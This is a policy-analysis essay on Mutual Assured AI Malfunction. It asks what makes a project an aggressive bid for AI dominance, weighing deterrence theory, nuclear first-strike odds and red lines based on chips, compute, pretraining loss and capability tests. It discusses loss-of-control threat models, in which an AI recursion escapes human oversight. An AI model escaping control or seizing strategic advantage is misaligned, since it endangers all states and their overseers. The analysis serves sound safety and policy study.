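# Defining an aggressive bid for AI dominance as a trigger for deterrence

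## What is the threat meant to prevent, and how is it meant to work?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. The paper argues that the leading powers can sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects, and that if each expects the others to do so, none will try to become the sole owner of the most powerful AI. The acronym alludes to MAD, mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch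 a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

Although the sentence is worded as a rule, its condition is very vague. The word "aggressive" presumably excludes some bids, but the sentence doesn't specify which. A bid begins before it succeeds, perhaps when the chips are bought, or perhaps only when AI systems start designing their successors. A private company could make one without orders from its government. "Dominance" might mean a lead of a few months or the power to disarm everyone else. Someone also has to decide that a bid is under way, presumably the rival that fears it.

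### Denial and punishment

To deter is to dissuade another party from an act by making it expect that the act will fail or do it more harm than good. Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence, and the Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, describes both. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, classically the destruction of an opponent's cities and industry. Deterrence by denial makes the act look infeasible or unlikely to succeed. MAD is deterrence by punishment, because a nuclear reply does not undo the first strike. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the sabotage takes away what the racing state was after.

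Pure denial is a demanding way to deter a government that wants dominance very badly, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the government values dominance at V, must spend C on the attempt, and thinks sabotage will stop it with probability p. If losing the project is the only penalty, the attempt looks worthwhile whenever (1 − p)V is greater than C. If V is 100 times C, which is not unreasonable when the prize is lasting supremacy, sabotage has to work more than 99 times in 100 to deter the attempt. If successful sabotage also brings a punishment as large as V, a success rate of about one half is enough. The calculation leaves out any loss from holding back, but a government may expect a rival to achieve dominance first. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternatives were worse.

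Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made a similar objection. They argued that a state has little reason to halt its own programme, because it loses about as much by halting as it would if somebody sabotaged the programme. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and it might turn to less alarming methods of development if rivals tied their threats to the most alarming ones. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless of the consequences if it faced a robust response. It is plausible that MAIM can be useful against a state that races anyway, but this is a more modest claim than the original one, that no power would dare to make a bid for dominance.

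Threatening sabotage is also different from carrying it out. A deterrent threat persuades a rival to refrain from something it could still do. A state that disables its rival's project instead makes the act impossible, which the economist Thomas Schelling called brute force. Because deterrence relies on persuasion, it depends on what the rival knows. A government can hardly choose to avoid provoking an attack if it does not know which of its projects would provoke one.

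### Why success and failure both look like threats

The feared prize is superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The route to it that worries them most is an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation, as distinct from AI that helps human researchers along. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, Hendrycks put figures on this. OpenAI, he said, might have 200 or so researchers. An AI able to do their work could run as 100,000 copies, each at a hundred times human speed. Multiplied out, that is the labour of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. (The multiplication takes for granted that chips and experiments can keep up with all that thinking, which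 they may well not.)

Suppose first that the rival succeeds and keeps control of what it has built. It could then put superhuman AI scientists and engineers to work on weapons. In the podcast, Hendrycks gives the examples of a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, and sensing good enough that submarines carrying nuclear missiles can no longer hide. Either would weaken the one guarantee a nuclear power has against conquest. At the extreme, the rival would hold a strategic monopoly, meaning that its power would override even other states' nuclear deterrents. Its promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

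The rival might instead lose control of its AI. An intelligence recursion would leave little room for human oversight, and Hendrycks pointed out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of such a process. A superintelligence that nobody controls endangers every state, including the allies of the one that built it. A government watching from outside does not need to know which outcome is coming. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both threaten its survival, so it will disable the project before either can happen.

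This argument is a dilemma, so it is valid only if its two branches cover every case, and they don't quite. In the paper, the first branch applies only if the rival retains control "and the AI is powerful". A project could cost a hundred billion dollars and produce a very good model that doesn't shift the military balance, and so never threaten its rivals' survival. The dilemma therefore justifies alarm about projects that would reach superintelligence, but it doesn't help a government that is deciding whether to attack identify which projects those are.

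The argument also requires sabotage to be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily, security is lax at most laboratories, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take years and slow the developer down. If they are right, a government can act while its rival's project is still vulnerable, and will prefer this to facing the finished product. Deterrence then works because each government, following the same reasoning, foresees that its own bid would end in sabotage and does not make one.

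### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacentres and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. They think the physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks said in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be extremely escalatory and that states could achieve the same end by milder means.

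An escalation ladder lets a worried state show growing concern before it does anything irreversible, and gives its rival a chance to stop. It also complicates the trigger, the condition that sets off the threatened response. The bottom rung is spying on a rival's technology, which states do all the time, even when no one has made a bid for dominance. Covert interference surely takes less suspicion to justify than bombing a building in another country. A usable definition of an aggressive bid would therefore have to set several thresholds, or at least specify which rung its threshold applies to.

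### Answering a forecast

Hendrycks and his co-authors use three different words for the threatened state's action. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the sabotage "preventive" in its abstract but refers to a "retaliatory response" in its conclusion. The accompanying essay in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, first describes the threat as one of "preemptive sabotage", then a paragraph later calls for the United States to make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

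Retaliation is a response to something the other side has already done. Preemption and prevention have settled meanings, which RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, sets out. A preemptive attack is based on the belief that the enemy is about to attack, and the standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack addresses a more distant danger. The attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the balance of power is about to shift in the enemy's favor. The classic case is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The study treats the two as ends of a continuum.

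Sabotaging an AI project is closer to prevention than to preemption. A state that is training a model may not have decided to attack anyone, and may be months or years from having the means to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption because states would act against projects they perceive as imminent threats, and they offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an analogy. But under the RAND study's definitions, the analogy undermines their choice of term, because a raid on a nuclear facility is the study's textbook case of prevention.

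Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument, that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive"; Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words fit the bid for total power, and that stopping it is self-defence. If they are right, the bid is the attack, and "retaliatory" is a defensible word for the sabotage. But their argument depends heavily on being able to recognise a bid, and the same datacentre and chips could be used for commercial work that is not an attack on anyone.

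Nuclear deterrence has much less of this difficulty. Wildeford says in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAD works partly because it has a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself. A red line is a trigger that one side has communicated to the other in advance, and a nuclear attack is so obvious a trigger that it hardly needs communicating. Nuclear powers have had false warnings of attack, but a state whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait until it is certain. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, considers this ability the real source of Cold War stability. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because it would make striking first a routine tool when peace under MAD depended on first strikes being futile.

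Under the reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state cannot wait until a rival has succeeded, because it may then have no means left to respond. It has to act on forecasts of whether the project will reach superintelligence and what would follow if it did. If those forecasts are wrong, the state may respond to a project that was not a bid for dominance (a false alarm) or fail to respond to one that was (a missed bid). With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. It is also hard for the state to learn from experience, because nobody can observe what a destroyed project would have become, and a false alarm can therefore look just like a successful defence.

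Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is not retaliation, and object that critics judge it by retaliatory standards, such as whether the victim can identify the attacker. They seem right about this, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a government regardless of who would carry it out. But instead of having to identify an attacker, the state making the threat now has to know when to strike.

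### A description and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that MAIM exists and that states should stabilise it. The strength of the first claim varies. In their abstract, they write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In their answers to frequently asked questions, they write that it "may soon exist" and that they are describing it, not advocating it. In *Time*, they expect that it "will become the default regime". Hendrycks said in the March 2025 podcast that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads the whole argument as a forecast of how great powers will behave, which is probably the fairest reading.

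Separating vulnerability from expectation removes some of the inconsistency. States could plausibly already damage one another's AI projects in 2025, though Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. (Disabling one leading project might not take hundreds.) It is less clear whether governments expected such attacks and held back because of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key stakeholders already believe in it, and recalls a standing danger of nuclear security, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply of September 2025, found that neither side seemed to think this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which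 putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. "Already describes" was therefore too strong, because a vulnerability can't deter governments that don't have it in mind.

The second claim is a recommendation, which can be judged separately from the first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that fear of a rival's superintelligence will push states towards sabotage whether or not anyone has a doctrine for it. They call this default "unstructured preemption" and want to make it more predictable. States would spell out their escalation ladders, discuss red lines with one another, and accept inspection or other forms of verification. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could interpret as preparation to race. Hendrycks would like datacentres to be located away from cities, so that cutting power to a datacentre does not black out a city.

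Others recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one state could impose itself on the rest. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's progress, and would have the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI ecosystem, along with the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These strategies are hard to combine with MAIM, because a threat of sabotage has little force against a project built to survive it. Much of the disagreement is about speed. A promise not to interfere asks a lot of the state that is behind if a recursion could turn a lead of a few months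 into an unanswerable one. But if Mazarr is right about the small steps, there may never be a moment that warrants an attack.

The threat can restrain the US or Chinese government only if that government can tell, before it approves a project, whether its rival would attack that project. To judge this, it needs to know exactly what would trigger an attack.

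## What makes a project an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance?

The word "bid" ordinarily implies intent. On this reading, a government makes a bid for dominance only if it wants dominance, so its rivals have to work out what it wants. A definition based only on conduct would instead count any project that would give its owner dominance if it succeeded, whatever the owner intended.

Intent is a poor test on its own. Governments hide their aims and change them, and one that acquired overwhelming power by accident could still decide to use it. Even an openly stated aim can mislead. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow their own development. Without that reason, the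 statement sounds like a bid for dominance. Even with it, an official in Beijing probably wouldn't be reassured, since the lead would be just as large.

A more basic problem is that the phrase "bid for dominance" describes only one of the two triggers in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It covers a rival that succeeds, but not a rival that loses control of its AI. Intent therefore cannot be the whole test, because a laboratory with entirely peaceful aims could lose control, as could a project that all the great powers ran together.

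It helps to distinguish the dominance trigger from the loss-of-control trigger, because a reassurance that eases one fear can worsen the other. If a government convincingly shows that it can control its superintelligence, its rivals have less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear conquest, since an AI that nobody can control is not much use as a weapon. Giving rivals copies of the model reduces their reason to fear conquest, but it increases the number of places where someone could lose control.

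### Aggression and ordinary competition

"Aggressive" distinguishes some bids for dominance from others only if it describes how a state pursues them. If it describes the aim, every bid for dominance is aggressive and the word adds nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to use it to describe the aim when they call the pursuit of total dominance coercive.

Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that if a state hardens its project against attack and dismisses demands for transparency while its rivals escalate, the rivals will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. But a state with no wish to dominate anyone would also protect its datacentres once somebody started attacking them. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, treats hardening, concealment and spare capacity as part of a standard defensive strategy in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*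 (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Hardening is therefore weak evidence of aggression, especially after the first act of sabotage.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, offers a better criterion in the same volume. He distinguishes a preemptive strike from a coalition's threat against a project that has broken well-defined safety and security standards. If states had agreed on such standards, for instance on human oversight of automated research, "aggressive" could mean breaking them. Without an agreement, each state has to set its own standard, and its rivals may not know what it is.

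### Whose project is it?

A project is unilateral in the relevant sense if the states that fear it have no comparable access to superhuman AI scientists, even if several governments share that access. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is about one state with sole access, but a threatened state has little reason to care how many governments are on the other side. If ten allied governments had access and China had none, China would hardly be safer than if only one had it.

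Private companies are harder to place. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state answers for a company's conduct if the company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A laboratory that raises private money and chooses its own research would normally fall outside this. Delaney treats the United States as a single actor but admits that this is a simplification, because independent companies make many of the key decisions. (Delaney expects Washington to take a more active part if China begins sabotaging American projects.)

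A rival government will probably care less about who directed the research than about who could use the result. Washington might be able to take over a superintelligence built by an American laboratory, but Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use it. Such doubts would weaken the dominance trigger, but they would hardly make Beijing less worried about an accident.

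For deterrence, a sensible test is whether the government could stop the project. Threatening the US government over a company's research makes sense only if the government can halt that research. If it can, and chooses not to after a clear warning, it has more or less adopted the project.

### How much power counts as dominance?

Dominance can mean, from weakest to strongest, an economic lead, military superiority that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact (such as much better drones or cyberweapons), or a strategic monopoly, which overrides those deterrents. Only the strongest sense fits the argument for sabotage. Rivals of the United States have lived with its economic and military advantages for decades without bombing its factories, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe most military asymmetries as harmful but bearable. A state that treated every large advantage as a bid for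 dominance would be threatening sabotage almost constantly.

Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, with which it could do so with negligible losses. The difference matters because a state that could defeat China but might lose a city or two has a good reason to leave China alone.

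### The gap and the level

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that superintelligence would bring dominance. They argued that China had stayed only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal whatever American laboratories built. Adam Khoja replied in the comments on Wildeford's article that this did not contradict the theory, because the danger to a state comes from the capability gap between it and its rival, not from the absolute level either has reached. Two states that both had superintelligence might balance each other. Khoja wrote that they would have less incentive to sabotage each other if both were highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout.

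This seems right about dominance, but it does not apply to loss of control. The damage an uncontrolled AI could do depends on how capable it is, and a rival with a nearly equal AI might be just as unable to stop it. A small gap could even increase the danger if it made both sides rush.

Khoja also argues that a short delay can become a large gap if research speeds up. If one country reaches every level of AI capability six months after another, the gap between them at any moment is whatever the leader has achieved in the last six months. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. At a decade per year, a six-month delay equals five years of research at the old pace, and at a decade per month it equals sixty years. This is why Khoja regards an attempt at an intelligence recursion as a bid for dominance,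 even though other kinds of AI development might not be.

The arithmetic assumes that the follower stays six months behind while the leader accelerates. If the follower steals the leader's model, the gap may nearly close, which is why Khoja counts such theft as arguably a form of sabotage. Research might also accelerate less than assumed if chips and experiments can't keep up. But the follower could fall further behind, particularly if the leader stopped releasing models that others could learn from.

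As of late 2026 the delay is a matter of months. Many estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka looks up when a closed model first matched each open model's score on a fixed index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American model had reached its score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found an average delay of four months across general capabilities in May, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

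Comparing open with closed models is only a rough way to compare countries, because some open models are American. Amazon's Ergo, for example, was 175 days behind when it came out. In a more direct comparison, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. These estimates may understate the lead if the most capable American models are unreleased.

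None of the figures amounts to dominance at or near the present pace of research, and there is no accepted number that would. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China was far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Could any gap cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that even superintelligence would probably not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Making its enemies richer would not change that. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly everything the opponent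 launched in return.

A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. If an opponent has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per warhead, it is about 82%. More fundamentally, Fearon argues that the attacker would not know these probabilities. Nobody can rehearse such an operation at full scale, and greater intelligence would not supply the missing test data. The opponent can also add decoys or move its weapons at random.

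A cyberattack on the opponent's command system might avoid this problem by disabling every weapon at once. Fearon answers that states already isolate these systems from outside networks to a significant degree and could isolate them further. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit can change course unpredictably, and adding more of them, along with decoys, soon makes tracking them all computationally infeasible. If missile defence became excellent, a nuclear power could turn to underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get a great deal past borders that governments try hard to close.

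Fearon makes a strong case against assuming that superintelligence brings a strategic monopoly, but the case is weaker if the recursion is very fast, because redesigning nuclear forces takes years. Fearon acknowledges that time lags could matter in conventional war, and they might matter here too. But the attacker would also face delays, since it would have to manufacture the sensors and interceptors that its AI designs. It would have to build faster than its opponent could adapt, which is harder than thinking faster. Fearon also offers no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so the argument doesn't affect the loss-of-control trigger. Nor does it apply to states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

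Even if Fearon is right, a government might still attack, because it would act on what it believed. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about advanced AI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching or what it would do. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Beliefs can also keep a government from attacking. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and Mueller thinks Beijing might be content to come second and focus on using the technology.

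A project should not count as a bid for dominance merely because another government believes it is one, though that belief may well be enough to provoke an attack. Otherwise any foreign project would qualify once a government feared it, and the developer would have no way of knowing what to avoid. A definition meant to guide conduct has to depend on whether the evidence supports the fear.

### Five cases

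Under a reasonable working definition, a state bids for dominance when it pursues, or declines to stop, a project with a serious chance of giving it a strategic monopoly, either alone or in a partnership that excludes its rivals. Loss of control is a separate reason for alarm. The table compares this conduct test with the intent test and the loss-of-control trigger.

| Case | Is dominance the aim? | Could it bring a strategic monopoly? | Could its makers lose control? |
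|---|---|---|---|
| Declared state crash programme | Yes, if the government says so | Only if it opens a very large gap | Depends on the method |
| Private laboratory automating its research | Usually not | Yes, if its state could use the results | Yes |
| Secret military project | Outsiders cannot tell | Only if the AI is general and far ahead | Depends on the method |
| Allied consortium | Depends on the members | Yes, over the states it excludes | Yes, if it attempts a recursion |
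| Export controls on a rival | Possibly | Not by themselves | No |

When a government declares a crash programme, there is no dispute over whose project it is. But politicians promise "leadership" in most technologies, and such a promise establishes at most a wish for an economic lead. It also matters who makes the declaration, because a crash programme in a country that is behind first narrows the gap. An intent test might still count that programme as a bid from the day it was announced. The conduct test would wait until the programme had a serious chance of overtaking the leader and pulling far ahead. That seems better, since a leader that sabotaged everyone who tried to catch up would be securing its own dominance.

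The two tests give the reverse results for the private laboratory. The company may only want to sell better software, so an intent test would clear it. But Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a definition that exempted them would miss the main danger. The conduct test includes these companies once AI systems are running the research themselves and the government could take over what they produce. The loss-of-control trigger doesn't depend on the government's role.

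Armed forces classify most of what they do, so secrecy alone doesn't make a military project a bid for dominance. In one of Fearon's examples, an AI that improved the targeting of conventional missiles might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious military advantage, but both countries' nuclear deterrents would survive it. A rival should still worry that secrecy would make it harder to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work by means such as training on the outputs of American models and copying proven techniques. A project that hid everything could therefore roughly double the delay without making faster progress itself.

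An allied consortium is less likely than a single government to use its power rashly, because several governments would have to agree. It could also pool chips and researchers and gain a larger lead. For the states outside it, a consortium is as unilateral as a national project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' volume, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. If the United States and China both belonged to such a body and had full access to its most advanced models, neither could reasonably accuse it of seeking dominance over them, though they could still lose control of a recursion they ran together.

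Export controls are a difficult case for Khoja's account, because a state can widen a capability gap by slowing its rival down as well as by speeding itself up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A test based only on the gap would treat such controls as a bid for dominance just as much as a new datacentre. But controls can't produce a strategic monopoly unless the state also has a project capable of turning its lead into one. Hendrycks and Khoja list blocked chip supplies among the ways to disrupt a rival's project, so the same policy could restrain a bid or assist one, depending on who adopts it. A state that restricts its rival's chips while attempting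 a recursion makes that recursion more threatening, and the rival can fairly take both into account.

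## Which observable events could serve as the line?

A government that wants to deter a bid for AI dominance needs to tie its threat to an event that outsiders can see, because nobody can directly observe "a serious chance of a strategic monopoly." The event must accompany that danger closely enough to justify the threat. Such an event is an indicator of a bid, and it becomes a red line once the government announces it.

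David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists what a red line needs. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. He doesn't list the requirement that harmless projects not cross the line. That matters just as much when the response is sabotage, because a false alarm then leads to an attack on a legitimate project.

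### Chips and the factories that make them

Frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips, so the earliest candidate is the point at which a state gathers them or builds the factories to make them. Abecassis suggests lines at chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in datacentres, because he wants deterrence to forestall advanced AI development altogether rather than interrupt it at a late stage. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. But chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, ship, house and supply with electricity, and rivals could monitor much of that activity without knowing what the chips were computing.

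*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 H100 chips provide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

This could work as a rule in a treaty, but it is a poor trigger for sabotage by one state acting alone. The United States and China both passed that concentration long ago, so a government that adopted the line would have to attack at once or exempt existing chips and threaten only additions. Most projects over the line would also be harmless. The same chips run customer-service chatbots and drug research, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's economic power to depend increasingly on how many it has.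 If they are right, capping a rival's chips would also limit its economy.

A line based on chips would miss bids that need few of them. Scher and colleagues think approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, would probably need far less computing power.

A line based on chips gives long warning about countries that are starting from nothing, but much less about the two that matter most, which already have chips. Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to break the rules and its success. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. But the draft agreement leaves existing chips in place, so a state that expelled the inspectors could move much faster.

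### A training run above a compute limit

A government could instead draw its line at the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

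The limits on chips and on training support each other. If an H100 sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second, 16 of them need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24. Someone with the largest permitted private cluster could train small models unobserved, but would need years to reach the banned amount of computation.

A limit on training compute is somewhat better targeted than a limit on chips, because it doesn't count the computing used to run finished models for customers. It still catches any company that trains a competitive chatbot. It also gives rivals less warning, because a large training run may last only weeks or months, and a rival must discover it before it ends to stop it.

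### How a fixed limit ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that once took C operations to train takes C/g^t after t years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and puts the gain at about sixfold a year.

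One possible limit is 10^26 operations, the level above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report their training runs. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. Even at threefold a year, it would take only 1.1 × 10^25. A developer could then build a model that the limit previously ruled out while staying well below the limit.

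To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. After two years, the allowance of 16 chips would shrink to fewer than two if efficiency rose threefold a year, and to less than half a chip if it rose sixfold. Scher and colleagues recognise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think that nobody should, so their draft also restricts research into better algorithms. They warn that progress can come in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

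Figures from Anthropic suggest that a threshold based on training compute could already miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and calls it bad news for agreements that depend on counting compute.

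That seems right, with two qualifications. Someone replying to the post noted that "most" allows for Anthropic's very largest models to have exceeded 10^26, so the limit might still identify those. Small projects may also benefit less from new methods than large ones do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and a factor of only about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that pattern continues, a limit will become outdated quickly for the leading developers and more slowly for a small clandestine project.

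Better algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance, so they would loosen a limit on training cost but not a limit on performance. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki meant this as a way for laboratories to pace themselves, not as a trigger for sabotage.

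Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on an index of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

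The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that developers' losses are hard to compare because they use different data and divide text into different units. A more basic drawback is that loss is harder for a foreign government to observe than chips are, since chips draw electricity and give off heat, while loss is a number on a company's computers.

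### A test for dangerous capabilities

The next candidate is a model's performance on a test. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that policy should depend on progress in highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, not on whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some developers already name intolerable capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make and use biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for this, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model improves their chances.

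A test of this kind can detect a serious danger that has little to do with dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues treat biological terrorism as a problem for nonproliferation and reserve mutual sabotage for other dangers. They reported in March 2025 that some systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on numerous virology benchmarks, but this brought no state closer to a strategic monopoly. Cyberattacks are more relevant to dominance, but Hendrycks and colleagues classify even a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure as "subnuclear", because the victim could still launch its missiles. By their account, autonomous research is the only one of these capabilities that leads naturally to a strategic monopoly.

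Abecassis considers drawing the line at the ability to automate AI research, before anyone uses it. He sees several difficulties. Models improve broadly, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model can improve considerably after it has been tested, through further training or better tools. A laboratory could therefore cross the line unintentionally and find out only afterwards, which is a problem for deterrence because a threat can influence only what people choose to do.

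A rival can test the models that a company releases, but those may not be the ones the rival fears. Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies keep more powerful models to themselves. A capability line also comes late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop before that stage. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling training is not enough, and someone also has to control how people run the model.

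### Fully autonomous AI research

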